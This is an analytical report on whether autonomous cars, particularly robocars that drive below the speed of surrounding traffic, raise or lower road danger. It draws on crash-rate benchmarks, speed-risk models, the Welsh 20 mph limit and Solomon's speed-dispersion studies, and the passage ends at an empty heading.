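# Do autonomous cars make roads more dangerous, and could slow ones make them safer?

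## What is being claimed, and how is road danger counted?

In a self-driving car, a computer uses cameras and other sensors to do some or all of the driving. Companies have tested these cars on public roads for more than fifteen years, and passengers in several American cities can now hail one with no human driver. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Some people think self-driving cars will inherently make roads more dangerous. Others think the cars will make roads safer, and that slow ones would do so even for people who never ride in them.

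The term "self-driving" is used both for cars that assist a human driver and for cars that need no driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. This is driver assistance, and it includes the Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system that Tesla sells to car owners, despite the name. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set places and conditions, with no human driver on board or in control. Level 5 removes those limits on place and conditions. In this report, "driverless car" means a Level 4 car, and a "robotaxi" is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Driver-assistance crashes are a poor guide to the safety of driverless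 cars because they usually involve a person who failed to supervise.

### The claim that automated cars add danger

The strongest form of this claim is that autonomous cars bring new dangers, even though a computer never drinks, tires or looks at a phone. David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, mentions cars that drove into flood water and through an active crime scene where police had their guns drawn. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation centre Mcity, told him that about 95% of automated vehicles' crashes and system disengagements happen in situations that are routine for a human. The cars in a fleet also share software, so one serious fault can affect all of them at once. Brad Templeton, an enthusiast for the technology, calls this the problem of monoculture in *Downsides to robocars*.

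In January 2015, Sivak and Schoettle of the University of Michigan's Transportation Research Institute issued a much-discussed warning about mixed traffic, in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. They wrote in *Road Safety with Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015) that during the transition, "safety might actually worsen, at least for the conventional vehicles." They were considering fully self-driving cars (Level 4, the top level on an older American scale). They thought zero deaths unrealistic and did not assume that such a car would ever outperform an experienced, middle-aged driver.

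Sivak and Schoettle argued that drivers have expectations about what another vehicle will do, which depend on the place, the type of vehicle and the age and sex of its driver. In many situations drivers also make eye contact and act on the response, which they can't do with a car that has no driver. Sivak and Schoettle expected self-driving and conventional vehicles to share the road for several decades, or indefinitely if some people go on wanting to drive, because vehicles stay in use for a long time. The average American car or light truck was then 11.4 years old, and in 2002 about 13% of the light trucks sold 25 years earlier were still in use.

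This argument is based on what was known about human drivers, not on crash data from mixed traffic, and the researchers said the size of the effect was still unknown. A critique from the same month, *Accident rates of self-driving cars*, complained that the conclusions offer little insight on a careful reading and sow doubt on a casual one. That seems fair to the wording, which relies on phrases like "might" and "not a foregone conclusion", but less fair to the substance, since the report makes a testable suggestion that human drivers may do worse around cars whose behavior they cannot predict. In October 2015 the same two researchers examined the first real crashes. *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) reported, among its findings, that the self-driving cars were at fault in none of their crashes and that the injuries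 were milder than in conventional ones. Neither finding rules out the danger the earlier report warned about, because a car can be legally blameless and still get hit because it surprised the driver behind.

### The claim that slow robocars make roads safer

A slow robocar is an automated car that drives slower than the human traffic around it. It stops in a shorter distance and hits with less force, so it should do little damage itself. The bolder claim is that it also slows other drivers, which would benefit people in ordinary cars and anyone crossing the street.

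This argument has no single source and has to be pieced together from several writers. Peter Georén, who directed a transport laboratory at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gave an early version in KTH's *Self-driving cars could change traffic behaviour* (2016). He said the cars would be sluggish, like driving behind his grandpa, but could influence drivers as police cars do and would probably make traffic safer in the end. Marcel Moran, a planning scholar at San José State University, gave a fuller version in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025). Waymo, Google's sister company, runs robotaxis that keep to the speed limit. Moran argued that this makes their crashes more likely to be survivable, and that their spread is a chance for human drivers to reset their habits. Waymo (2023) itself claimed only that its cars would contribute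 to safer streets by respecting the limit.

The most exact statement is older and concerns human drivers. Intelligent speed adaptation is a device that warns a driver who passes the speed limit, or prevents the car from passing it. Searson, Woolley and Crotty, in *An exploratory study to determine if a critical mass exists* (finished in 2011, published in 2024), state that cars with the device have a lower crash risk and that, by travelling slower, they make other cars travel slower too. They cite Archer and Aberg (2000), who called the second effect "contagion". Liu and Tate (2004), in *Network effects of intelligent speed adaptation systems*, simulated a mixture of cars with and without the device on the streets of east Leeds. A Canadian programme relies on volunteers instead of electronics. They pledge to drive at the posted limit, and Parachute's *Pace Car Community Guide* (2019) calls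 each of their cars a "mobile speed bump".

These writers have two mechanisms in mind but seldom separate them. A car acting as a speed bump obstructs the driver behind, who slows because there is no way past and speeds up again when the lane clears. Georén's police car and Moran's change of habits influence drivers' sense of what is normal, and could affect people who are not stuck behind anything. The traffic simulations can test only obstruction, because their drivers have no habits to change.

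### Three meanings of "slow"

A robocar may be slow because its maker has capped its speed. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Case for Lower Speed Autonomous Vehicle On-Road Testing* (2018) that companies should test below 25 mph first, because a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at that speed and because, as he put it, something will go wrong. He did not propose a permanent cap for all automated cars. Templeton expects some caps for cost or convenience, for example on an empty delivery robot that doesn't need to arrive quickly, or on a sleeper car that drives overnight at 35 mph, taking eight hours for a trip that would take four at 70.

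A robocar may also be slow only relative to other drivers, because it keeps to a speed limit that they exceed. Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) reports that 33% to 49% of human drivers were speeding on surface streets in Phoenix and San Francisco, depending on the type of road. The paper behind that figure, Campolettano (2025), used the speeds of human drivers travelling in the opposite direction, to limit the influence of Waymo's own cars on nearby traffic. Companies choose whether their cars keep to the limit. Waymo's policy is to follow it with small exceptions, while Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* describes videos of Tesla robotaxis going five or more miles per hour over it. When the parts maker Delphi sent a law-abiding prototype from San Francisco to New York in 2015, other drivers responded with "indecent hand gestures", according to a Delphi engineer in IEEE Spectrum's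 *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*.

In *Going the Speed Limit*, Brad Templeton argues that holding robocars to the speed limit on American freeways is a mistake, because they would obstruct traffic and their occupants would be tempted to take the wheel. He assumes one fatal crash per 360 million miles for a robocar held to 65 mph, one per 300 million for a robocar allowed 75, and one per 180 million for a human at 75. If those guesses are right, the limit saves no lives once humans take over a fifth of the driving. This objection is reasonable for a privately owned car with a steering wheel, but much weaker for a robotaxi, whose passenger cannot take over and can at most choose another ride next time.

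Hesitant driving is different from slow driving. Georén described Google's cars stuck at four-way stops, waiting for a gap that never came because other drivers kept going first. Such a car may cruise at an ordinary speed but stop or wait where people do not expect it to. A company can train the car out of this without changing its speed policy. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

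People often confuse these meanings. In November 2015 a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with traffic backing up behind it. The car was near its top speed, because Google had capped that prototype at 25 mph, but Crowe (2015), in *Google Self-Driving Car Pulled Over for Driving too Slowly*, took the incident as a sign that the cars drive too cautiously. The argument that slow robocars are safer depends on speed caps and on keeping to the speed limit. Hesitant driving doesn't support that argument, and is part of the complaint that the cars behave oddly.

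### Rates, miles and the human benchmark

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity that a group of vehicles is involved in, including those that were someone else's fault, divided by the miles the group drives. Severity ranges from property damage through any injury and serious injury to death. The level matters because a fleet could have many minor collisions but rarely hurt anyone. The worst crashes are also the rarest. According to Zipper, Americans drive around 80 million miles for every death, so ten million miles without one is very little evidence about a fleet's death rate. Waymo pools deaths with serious injuries to have more events to count, but Zipper points out that records of serious injuries are more often incomplete.

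The miles in the denominator are the exposure, the amount of driving over which crashes can occur. They can be misleading, because about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with no passenger in the car. Empty seats alone would reduce harm to occupants however well or badly the car drives, as Koopman remarked to Zipper, but they would not reduce harm to pedestrians.

Judging whether a fleet is safer than people requires a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers adjusted for place, road type and reporting. Liu objected that comparing Waymo with all human driving was "not apples to apples" because, as of early 2026, Waymo's miles came mostly from urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Differences in reporting, by contrast, bias raw comparisons of minor crashes in favor of human drivers. Since 2021 a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies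 to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whereas people often settle minor crashes privately without reporting them.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Sivak and Schoettle drew the death rate per mile as a U-shaped curve over the driver's age, lowest in the middle, so an autonomous car might be safer than the average driver but not as safe as drivers at the safest ages. The car's own safety can also change with its software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update, because the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

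### From crash rates to total harm

Suppose that somebody has done all this properly and the driverless car comes out safer per mile. It still does not follow that fewer people get hurt. Total harm, meaning all the deaths and injuries on a road network, obeys a simple identity:

*total harm = (human miles × human rate) + (automated miles × automated rate)*

In this report, a rate is the number of people hurt per mile. Someone hurt in a crash between an autonomous car and a human-driven one must be counted in the rate for only one of them. Simply adding a company's published figures to an ordinary human rate could count that person twice.

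The human rate complicates the calculation because it may change with the share of automated cars. It would fall if automated cars obstructed human drivers or improved their habits, and rise if they confused or frustrated them. Many traffic models use fixed parameters for human drivers. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, tests that practice. It separates two possible effects of an increase in automated trucks. Drivers may change how they follow a given kind of vehicle, or they may follow each kind as before but find automated trucks ahead of them more often.

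We can illustrate the identity with an imaginary city where people drive 1,000 million miles a year, with one injury per million miles. Automated cars there always have half that injury rate.

| Case | Human miles (millions) | Human rate | Automated miles (millions) | Automated rate | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated cars | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| Much new driving | 920 | 1.00 | 200 | 0.50 | 1,020 |
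| Human drivers slow down | 900 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.50 | 860 |
| Human drivers do worse | 900 | 1.06 | 100 | 0.50 | 1,004 |

In the second row, robotaxis drive 200 million miles, half of them empty. Of the 100 million miles with a passenger, 80 million replace human driving and the rest replace bus rides, walks or staying at home. Injuries rise by 2% even though the cars are twice as safe as human drivers. If an automated car is half as dangerous as a human driver, at least half of its miles must replace human driving to keep injuries from rising. If it is only 20% safer, the share must be at least four-fifths. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20% safer increase total driving by 30%, and crashes rise by 4%. His arithmetic (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04) holds if automated cars do all the driving.

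In the third row, automated cars replace human miles one for one and make up a tenth of the traffic, yet injuries fall by 14%. If the human injury rate stayed the same, even automated cars that never hurt anybody could cut injuries by only 10%. The extra reduction comes entirely from the assumed 10% drop in the human rate, and the bolder half of the slow-robocar claim depends on a drop of that kind.

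The last row illustrates the Michigan warning with numbers. Even with no extra driving and automated cars as good as before, a 6% rise in the human rate is enough to cancel the gain. A robotaxi company's own crash record would not fully show either change, because it leaves out crashes that didn't involve the company's cars.

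## How much does going slower reduce crashes, injuries and deaths?

A car keeps moving at full speed while its driver notices a danger and reaches for the brake pedal, and the distance it covers in that time grows in proportion to its speed. The braking distance grows with the square of speed, because the brakes have to remove the car's kinetic energy, which grows the same way. At 40 mph a car has four times as much kinetic energy as at 20 mph, so it needs four times the distance to brake.

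Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Templeton, in *The Valley of Danger*, puts human reaction time at about three-quarters of a second and the braking distance from 55 mph on dry pavement at about 50 metres, which implies a deceleration of roughly 6 metres per second squared. The speed at which the car reaches the pedestrian then follows from

*impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left for braking*

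| Initial speed | Reaction distance | Distance left for braking | Distance needed for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 6.7 m | 13.3 m | 6.7 m | Stops 6.6 m short |
| 30 mph | 10.1 m | 9.9 m | 15.0 m | Hits at 17 mph |
| 40 mph | 13.4 m | 6.6 m | 26.6 m | Hits at 35 mph |

The driver at 40 mph covers two-thirds of the gap before braking. The car's impact speed is then double that of the car that was travelling at 30 mph, and its energy at impact is four times as great.

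Koopman's *The Case for Lower Speed Autonomous Vehicle On-Road Testing* describes a pedestrian's risk of death as an S-shaped curve that rises with impact speed. The risk is nearly flat and close to zero below 20 mph, and much higher above about 30 mph. In the example, the car that started at 30 mph hits at a speed on the flat part of the curve, and the car that started at 40 mph hits at a speed on the steep part.

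Estimates of the risk at a given speed differ. The World Health Organization curve that Koopman used rests on data from 1991. Emergency care has probably improved since then, which would lower the risk, but the spread of SUVs may have raised it. The Welsh Government notes in its casualty statistics that police record deaths well but miss many lesser injuries, so a curve drawn from police records alone would make collisions look deadlier than they are.

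### From one car to a whole road network

Researchers usually describe the effect of speed across many roads with one of two formulas. The Power Model depends on the ratio between the new average speed and the old one:

*Y₁ = Y₀ × (V₁ / V₀)^α*

The Exponential Model depends on the difference between them:

*Y₁ = Y₀ × e^(β × (V₁ − V₀))*

Y₀ and Y₁ are the numbers of crashes or deaths before and after the change, V₀ and V₁ are the average speeds, and α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. Nilsson used the laws of physics to propose Power Model exponents of 2 for injury crashes, 3 for fatal and serious crashes together, and 4 for fatal crashes.

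*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) fitted both formulas to studies from 13 countries with data at least partly from after 2000. It included only changes in speed limits or enforcement, and left out speed humps and similar measures because these alter the road as well as the speed. This gave 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. The best values are α = 5.5 and β = 0.08 per km/h for deaths, and α = 3.9 and β = 0.06 per km/h for injury crashes. With the Power Model, a 10% cut in average speed would prevent 44% of deaths and 34% of injury crashes.

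The Power Model and the Exponential Model both fit the data closely, but they give different answers at low speeds. For a drop from 30 to 20 mph, the Power Model predicts 89% fewer deaths and the Exponential Model predicts 72% fewer. The Power Model uses the proportional change in speed, so it predicts the same reduction for a drop from 90 to 60 mph. The Exponential Model uses the absolute change, which is only 10 mph (16 km/h). The pooled studies don't show which prediction is closer. The lowest average speed in any of them was about 28 mph (46 km/h), so any precise figure for traffic that averages 20 mph is an extrapolation.

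The exponent of 3.9 for injury crashes is also less certain than it looks. Elvik and colleagues got it by grouping the estimates into bands of initial speed, chaining the bands together and fitting a curve. A plain weighted average of the estimates was 2.4, or 2.2 after correcting for publication bias, which arises when journals don't publish findings that are hard to explain, such as more crashes at lower speeds. With an exponent of 2.4, a 10% cut in speed would still prevent 22% of injury crashes, compared with 34% at 3.9.

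An earlier review by Elvik put the exponent for injury crashes at about 2.1. In their 2019 paper, Elvik and colleagues suggest that newer cars may have made speed matter more. An old car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, while one with stability control and emergency brake assistance might just avoid the crash at 50. In Norway, cars with stability control accounted for 1% of the distance driven in 1996 and 86% in 2018. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the few studies behind this idea, but if it is right, it should also apply to automated cars that brake well.

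These results all concern the average speed of traffic, but a slow robocar is at first one slow car among many. Elvik and colleagues re-analysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with those of other cars at the crash sites. In the 1997 study's sample, 29 of the 234 cars travelling at 60 km/h had crashed, compared with 9 of the 11 at 80 km/h. The relation between speed and crashes had the same shape for individual drivers as for average traffic speed, but was perhaps slightly weaker, with a coefficient of 0.046 per km/h.

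Take a street where people drive at 30 mph and a robocar keeps to a limit of 25. The robocar is 8 km/h slower, so its risk of a crash is

*e^(−0.046 × 8) = 0.69*

times what it would be at 30 mph, a reduction of 31%. The coefficient of 0.046 gives more weight to speeds at which more cars crashed. Without that weighting it is 0.030, and the reduction shrinks to 21%.

Even the smaller figure may overstate the benefit of slowing robocars down. Hauer criticized the Australian studies for not controlling for drivers' characteristics. If people who speed also take other risks, those risks account for some of the danger attributed to speed, and slowing down a computer driver would bring less benefit. The calculation also leaves out any danger from driving slower than the surrounding traffic.

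### The Welsh 20 mph limit

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit from 30 to 20 mph on restricted roads, which are usually residential or busy pedestrian streets with street lights. The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from 870 km to about 13,000 km. Because most 30 mph roads became 20 mph roads, the official comparison counts both types together, before and after the change. England and Scotland left such limits to local highway authorities, which makes them useful for comparison.

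Drivers slowed down by much less than 10 mph. The average speed on main roads fell from 28.9 to 24.6 mph, according to the Welsh Government's *20mph speed limits* (2024). A campaigners' briefing, *Wales casualties 1st 18 months*, puts the overall fall at 2.4 mph.

*What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, gives the clearest comparison. It measured the change in casualties (people killed or injured) between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, using four-quarter averages to smooth out seasonal variation.

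| Nation | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | −23.8% | +4.4% |
| England | −5.2% | −3.1% |
| Scotland | +3.1% | −6.4% |

This pattern is hard to explain without the new limit. Collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads in Wales had been declining for a decade, but a general decline would not be limited to those roads in Wales. The campaigners' briefing also cites the insurer Esure, which reported vehicle damage claims 20% lower than expected. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on police records.

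The latest figures show a bigger fall. Police recorded 378 casualties on the 20 and 30 mph roads from April to June 2026, down from 584 in the same quarter of 2023 (Browning, 2026, *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*). The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* presents these figures as more evidence that the limit is working. A single quarter can be misleading, though. There were 1,469 collisions on these roads in all of 2025, 22% fewer than in 2022 but 2% more than in 2024.

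The new limit is unlikely to account for the whole 35% fall, because casualties also seem to have fallen on the Welsh roads that kept their limits. In the latest quarter, casualties on all Welsh roads were 25% lower than three years earlier. If the 20 and 30 mph roads had about half of all casualties before the change, as the annual totals suggest, casualties on the other roads must have fallen by about 15%. Lee Waters, the former minister who oversaw the change, told Browning that casualties had not fallen on those other roads, which was true up to the end of 2024 but does not fit the latest quarter.

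People inside cars benefited too. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports that around 400 fewer drivers and passengers were killed or injured on the 20 and 30 mph roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23.

The political party Reform UK wants to scrap Wales's 20mph limit and cites 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in 2025 (Peters, 2026, *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*). The Welsh Government's annual release gives a lower count of 1,207, which is still 19% more than in 2022. Much of this increase may come from a change in recording. Two of the four Welsh police forces now use a fixed list of injuries to decide severity instead of officers' judgement, and the list classes more injuries as serious.

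Senedd Research, using figures adjusted for the change in recording, found that up to the end of 2024 the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 17.4% on 20 and 30 mph roads and rose by 7.4% on faster roads, where the default limit had not changed. Welsh roads may still have a real problem, because adjusted figures for all of Wales rose by a further 9% in 2025, against 4% in England. But that rise is a poor argument against the 20 mph limit unless it turns out to be on the roads the limit covers.

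Road deaths are too rare to show on their own whether Wales's 20mph limit makes roads safer. Wales had 96 in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025. Price (2026) reports in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* that road safety campaigners accused Reform politicians of wrongly blaming the limit for the latest rise. Changes of this size could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence either for or against the limit.

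A more serious weakness is the lack of official figures for traffic on roads with different limits, which the UK's statistics regulator, OSR, points out. Traffic in Wales as a whole rose by 2% between 2022 and 2025, but some drivers, and therefore some crashes, may have moved from 20 mph streets to faster roads. OSR also notes that the main speed data come from only 38 sites, and recommends comparing collisions in the three years before the change with those in the three years after it. The final official evaluation is due in 2029.

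For a fall of 2.4 mph (3.9 km/h) in average speed, the Exponential Model predicts 21% fewer injury crashes, close to the 22% drop in collisions in Wales between 2022 and 2025. For the 4.3 mph fall on main roads, it predicts 34% fewer. The match therefore depends on which speed figure represents the whole network, which makes Wales a weak test of the model. The Welsh result is better evidence that slowing town traffic by a few miles per hour can prevent a substantial share of injury crashes, perhaps close to a fifth.

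### Why low speed helps a machine

An automated car can react only to what its sensors detect. When Templeton wrote his essay in 2014, the laser sensors (lidar) on most robocars detected objects well to about 70 metres, and to about 100 metres for something as big as a car. At 55 mph, braking took 50 metres, which left some margin. At 80 mph, braking alone took almost 100 metres, so the car could not stop for a sudden obstacle. Lidars with a range of 200 to 300 metres, which were then uncommon, would remove this limit.

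Longer range does not help when somebody darts out from behind a parked truck. If the pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead, as in the earlier example, a car at 40 mph hits them at 20 mph even if it brakes instantly. To stop in time, a car at 30 mph has just under 0.4 seconds to detect the person and start braking, while a car at 20 mph has 1.5 seconds.

A computer needs some of that time to interpret its sensor data. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, describe an autonomous car as a network of sensors that may disagree. For example, one camera may detect a pedestrian who is not yet in another camera's view. The car has to reconcile such differences before it acts. A more accurate picture takes longer to compute, so engineers must decide how much certainty the car needs.

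Cooper and Levy argue that how long a car should take to confirm a possible pedestrian depends on where it is. It may do best to take its time if the pedestrian is far off on an empty country road, but an extra half-second of checking could be catastrophic on a busy city street.

In their argument, "speed" means how quickly the car decides, but driving slowly makes it easier to choose between braking sooner and checking for longer. In the 30 mph example, a car that starts braking after a quarter of a second stops short of the pedestrian. If it starts half a second later, it hits the pedestrian at 17 mph. At 20 mph it stops in time in both cases, so its engineers can allow more time for checking without putting the pedestrian at risk. They can also make the car less likely to brake hard for a false alarm, which can injure a passenger.

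Low speed helps even when the software never recognises the pedestrian and so can't use the extra time to brake. A car that doesn't brake hits the pedestrian at its travelling speed, and if that is below 20 mph, the pedestrian will probably survive. Koopman notes that slowing by even 5 or 10 mph just before impact can make a large difference, but a slower car depends less on this last-second braking working. This supports his case for testing at low speed first.

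Koopman also wanted companies to do as much safety validation as possible below 25 mph and reuse that evidence at higher speeds. A car that cannot tell a person riding a bicycle from a person walking beside one at 25 mph will have worse problems at 45. Koopman clarified that he meant slow tests of a car designed to go fast, with most or all of the same sensors and software, after some readers objected that low-speed systems are completely different from faster ones. That answers the objection for testing, but good results at 25 mph cannot show that the car will see far enough ahead at 45.

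Templeton's "valley of danger" is a dip in a rough graph of safety against speed. At up to about 12 mph, driverless vehicles can stop quickly and do little harm if they hit someone. Operators have run them among pedestrians at these speeds, though teenagers tested one shuttle, the Navia, by trying to throw themselves under its wheels. Safety is lowest at around 40 to 45 mph, on the fastest city streets, where cars still meet cyclists and pedestrians. It improves again on freeways, which exclude both.

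In a reply to Templeton's blog post about the essay (2014), a reader named John Niles said that traffic complexity matters more than speed. He has a point, and Templeton had suggested that driving at 55 mph on a freeway might be easier for a robocar than driving at 15 mph on a busy street. But Niles also thought that streets with driveways and intersections get harder for a robocar as its speed increases. A company can't change the layout of those streets, but it can make its cars drive more slowly there or avoid them.

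## Is a car that goes slower than the traffic a hazard?

A slow autonomous car may be a danger because drivers behind it have to notice that it is slower and brake or overtake, and they could make a mistake each time. Enough mistakes could cancel out the safety benefit of the car's shorter stopping distance and softer impacts. The concern is speed dispersion, which is how much speeds vary among vehicles on the same road.

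The American truckers' association OOIDA, in *Differential speed limits make roads less safe* (2018), uses this argument against setting lower speed limits for trucks than for cars. It relies on a 1964 government study, which is still the best-known evidence that slow vehicles are dangerous.

### The U-shaped curve

Solomon (1964), in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, studied 600 miles of two-lane and four-lane rural highway in 11 American states. His teams measured the speeds of 290,000 drivers with concealed devices. For nearly 10,000 drivers who had crashed on the same roads, he took the speed before the crash from accident reports, where it was an estimate by the police, the driver or a third party. He then divided the number of vehicles in crashes at each speed by the miles that all vehicles drove at that speed. These are some of the daytime results,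 when the average speed was 52 mph:

| Speed before the crash | Share of all miles | Vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles | People injured per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 mph or less | 0.1% | 43,238 | 10,161 |
| 23–32 mph | 1.0% | 1,147 | 329 |
| 38–42 mph | 9.0% | 223 | 59 |
| 48–52 mph | 25.7% | 127 | 56 |
| 63–72 mph | 11.1% | 84 | 58 |
| 73 mph or more | 1.4% | 139 | 175 |

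Solomon found that crash rates were lowest for cars travelling at or slightly above the average speed on their road, and rose the further a car's speed was from this, in either direction. In a third of the two-car rear-end collisions he studied, the cars had been travelling at speeds at least 30 mph apart, compared with 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic.

Cirillo (1968) found a similar curve for about 2,000 vehicles in daytime crashes on interstate freeways, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998). That analysis included only crashes between vehicles going in the same direction, so it left out drivers who ran off the road alone and could not show whether slow driving raises or lowers the overall risk of crashing.

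Solomon's table also suggests that moderately slow vehicles crash more often but less severely. Vehicles at 38–42 mph were in 76% more crashes per mile than vehicles at 48–52 mph, yet the number of people injured per mile was nearly the same. The slower group had 26 injuries per 100 vehicles in crashes, compared with 44 in the faster group. If Solomon counted only each vehicle's own occupants, this comparison leaves out people in faster cars who were hurt when they ran into a slow one.

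### Why a slow car meets more traffic

Hauer (1971), in *Accidents overtaking and speed control*, proposed that the U comes from overtaking. Imagine a long road where vehicles can pass each other freely, and a car driving along it at speed v. Let k(u) be the number of vehicles per mile that travel at speed u. If u is higher than v, those vehicles gain u − v miles on the car every hour, so the car meets all of them that started within that distance behind it. There are k(u) × (u − v) of these. The car catches up with slower vehicles in the same way, so its total number of encounters per hour is

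*N(v) = Σ k(u) × |u − v|*

where the sum runs over all the speeds on the road.

If the car speeds up by 1 mph, it has one fewer encounter per hour for every faster vehicle in a mile of road, and one more for every slower vehicle. The number of encounters is therefore lowest at the median speed, where there are as many slower vehicles as faster ones. It rises as the car's speed gets further from the median in either direction, so a graph of encounters against the car's speed is U-shaped.

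If a robocar drives at 25 mph on a street with 20 vehicles per mile, all travelling at 35 mph, other drivers catch up with it 20 × (35 − 25) = 200 times an hour, or 8 times per mile it travels. At 30 mph, this would happen 100 times an hour, or 3.3 times per mile. A car doing 45 mph would catch up with other vehicles 200 times an hour, but only 4.4 times per mile, because it spends less time on each mile. The same gap in speed therefore produces more encounters per mile for a slow car than for a fast one.

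The effect also depends on how many slow cars there are. The number of encounters per hour on each mile of road is the number of slow cars on it, times the number of fast ones, times the difference between their speeds. If 2 of the 20 vehicles on a mile do 25 mph and the other 18 do 35, there are 2 × 18 × 10 = 360 encounters per hour. With ten of each there are 1,000, and with 18 slow cars there are 360 again. If human drivers kept their speed, encounters would increase as the share of slow robocars grew to half the traffic, then decrease as it grew further.

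This theory describes encounters but doesn't predict how many of them end in a crash. It also assumes that drivers can overtake freely. On a street with one lane each way, drivers who catch up with a robocar may have to queue behind it, and each new arrival must slow down for the last car in the queue.

If encounters of this kind were a main cause of crashes, many crashes would involve vehicles going the same way. The Federal Highway Administration cites a count for 1996 in which such crashes made up less than a third of all crashes and only 5% of fatal ones. Many of them probably happened because a car slowed to turn or stop and the driver behind was too close or too fast, which could happen at any cruising speed.

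### Which slow vehicles were crashing?

Vehicles in Solomon's slowest group, at 22 mph or less, drove 0.1% of the daytime miles but were a fifth of all the vehicles in crashes. Few people cruise at 20 mph on a highway where the average is 52, but drivers do slow to that speed to turn into a driveway, and Solomon could not separate crashes at intersections from the rest. He thought up to half of the vehicles at 10–30 mph might have crashed at intersections, but argued that removing them would not change his basic finding because the rates at low speeds were so high.

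His speed measurements made the problem worse because his teams took them where traffic moved at the typical speed for the road, away from junctions. A car that was hit after slowing to turn counted as a slow vehicle in a crash, but the slow driving people do near junctions was largely missing from the mileage data.

The Research Triangle Institute's *Speed and Accidents Volume I* (1970) dealt with this directly. Trained investigators examined crashes on the state roads of Monroe County, Indiana, and magnetic sensors under one of the highways recorded the speeds of passing traffic. Two members of the team, West and Dunn, published the results in 1971. Of 200 crashes, 88 (44%) involved a vehicle that was turning or one that was reacting to a turning vehicle. Without those crashes, the rates were:

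| Speed compared with average traffic | Vehicles in crashes | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15.5 mph slower | 24 | 9.8 |
| 5.5 to 15.5 mph slower | 20 | 0.8 |
| Within 5.5 mph | 54 | 0.8 |
| 5.5 to 15.5 mph faster | 32 | 1.3 |
| More than 15.5 mph faster | 24 | 9.8 |

The curve is still U-shaped, though much flatter than Solomon's, and the institute concluded that driving much slower than other traffic is dangerous. But vehicles 5.5 to 15.5 mph slower than average showed no higher risk than vehicles near the average. A robocar doing 25 mph in 35 mph traffic would fall in that band. The band contained only 20 vehicles, though, so the study could easily have missed a real increase in risk of as much as 60%.

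The rate of 9.8 for the slowest vehicles may be too high. One of the crashes in the report involved a car stopping for a flagman, and the investigators put its speed at 0 mph in traffic that averaged 56. Turning vehicles were left out, but this car was not turning, so it would apparently have been counted in the slowest group.

Crashes of turning cars show that a car that slows down suddenly is at risk. But every car has to turn, whatever speed it cruises at, so these crashes aren't evidence that cruising at 25 mph instead of 35 is dangerous. Leaving them out therefore doesn't hide a danger of cruising slowly, even if turning cars get hit because they are slow. The crashes are more relevant to robocars that hesitate, but the rear-end crash records of automated cars are a better test of that risk.

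### How errors in speed can produce a U

Researchers rarely know exactly how fast a car was going before it crashed. *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk* (Davis, Davuluri and Pei, 2006) cites White and Wilson (1970), who showed that plausible errors in the estimated speeds of crashed cars can produce a U-shaped curve even if speed has no effect on risk.

Suppose that speeds on a road follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 mph, which is typical of the Indiana roads, and that every driver has the same risk. The true speeds of the crashed cars will then follow the same bell curve. If the estimates of those speeds have random errors that also have a standard deviation of 7 mph, the estimated speeds will be more spread out than the true ones. Too many crashed cars will seem to have been unusually slow or unusually fast. At d mph from the average, the apparent risk compared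 with the risk at the average is

*e^(d² / (4 × 7²))*

which is 1.7 at 10 mph, 3.2 at 15 mph and 7.7 at 20 mph. At 30 mph it is almost 100.

Solomon calculated that his curve would change only slightly if every driver had understated his speed by 5 mph. But that calculation covers only errors in one direction, and random errors widen the spread of speeds even when they cancel out on average. About 21% of his crash reports had no speed estimate, so he assigned speeds to those vehicles based on other characteristics of the car and driver. The Research Triangle Institute sensibly used just five wide speed bands to limit the effect of errors, but this can't remove it. The example doesn't prove that Solomon's U was an illusion, because real errors may not follow a bell curve, but it does make the steep ends of the curve hard to trust.

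### The Australian studies

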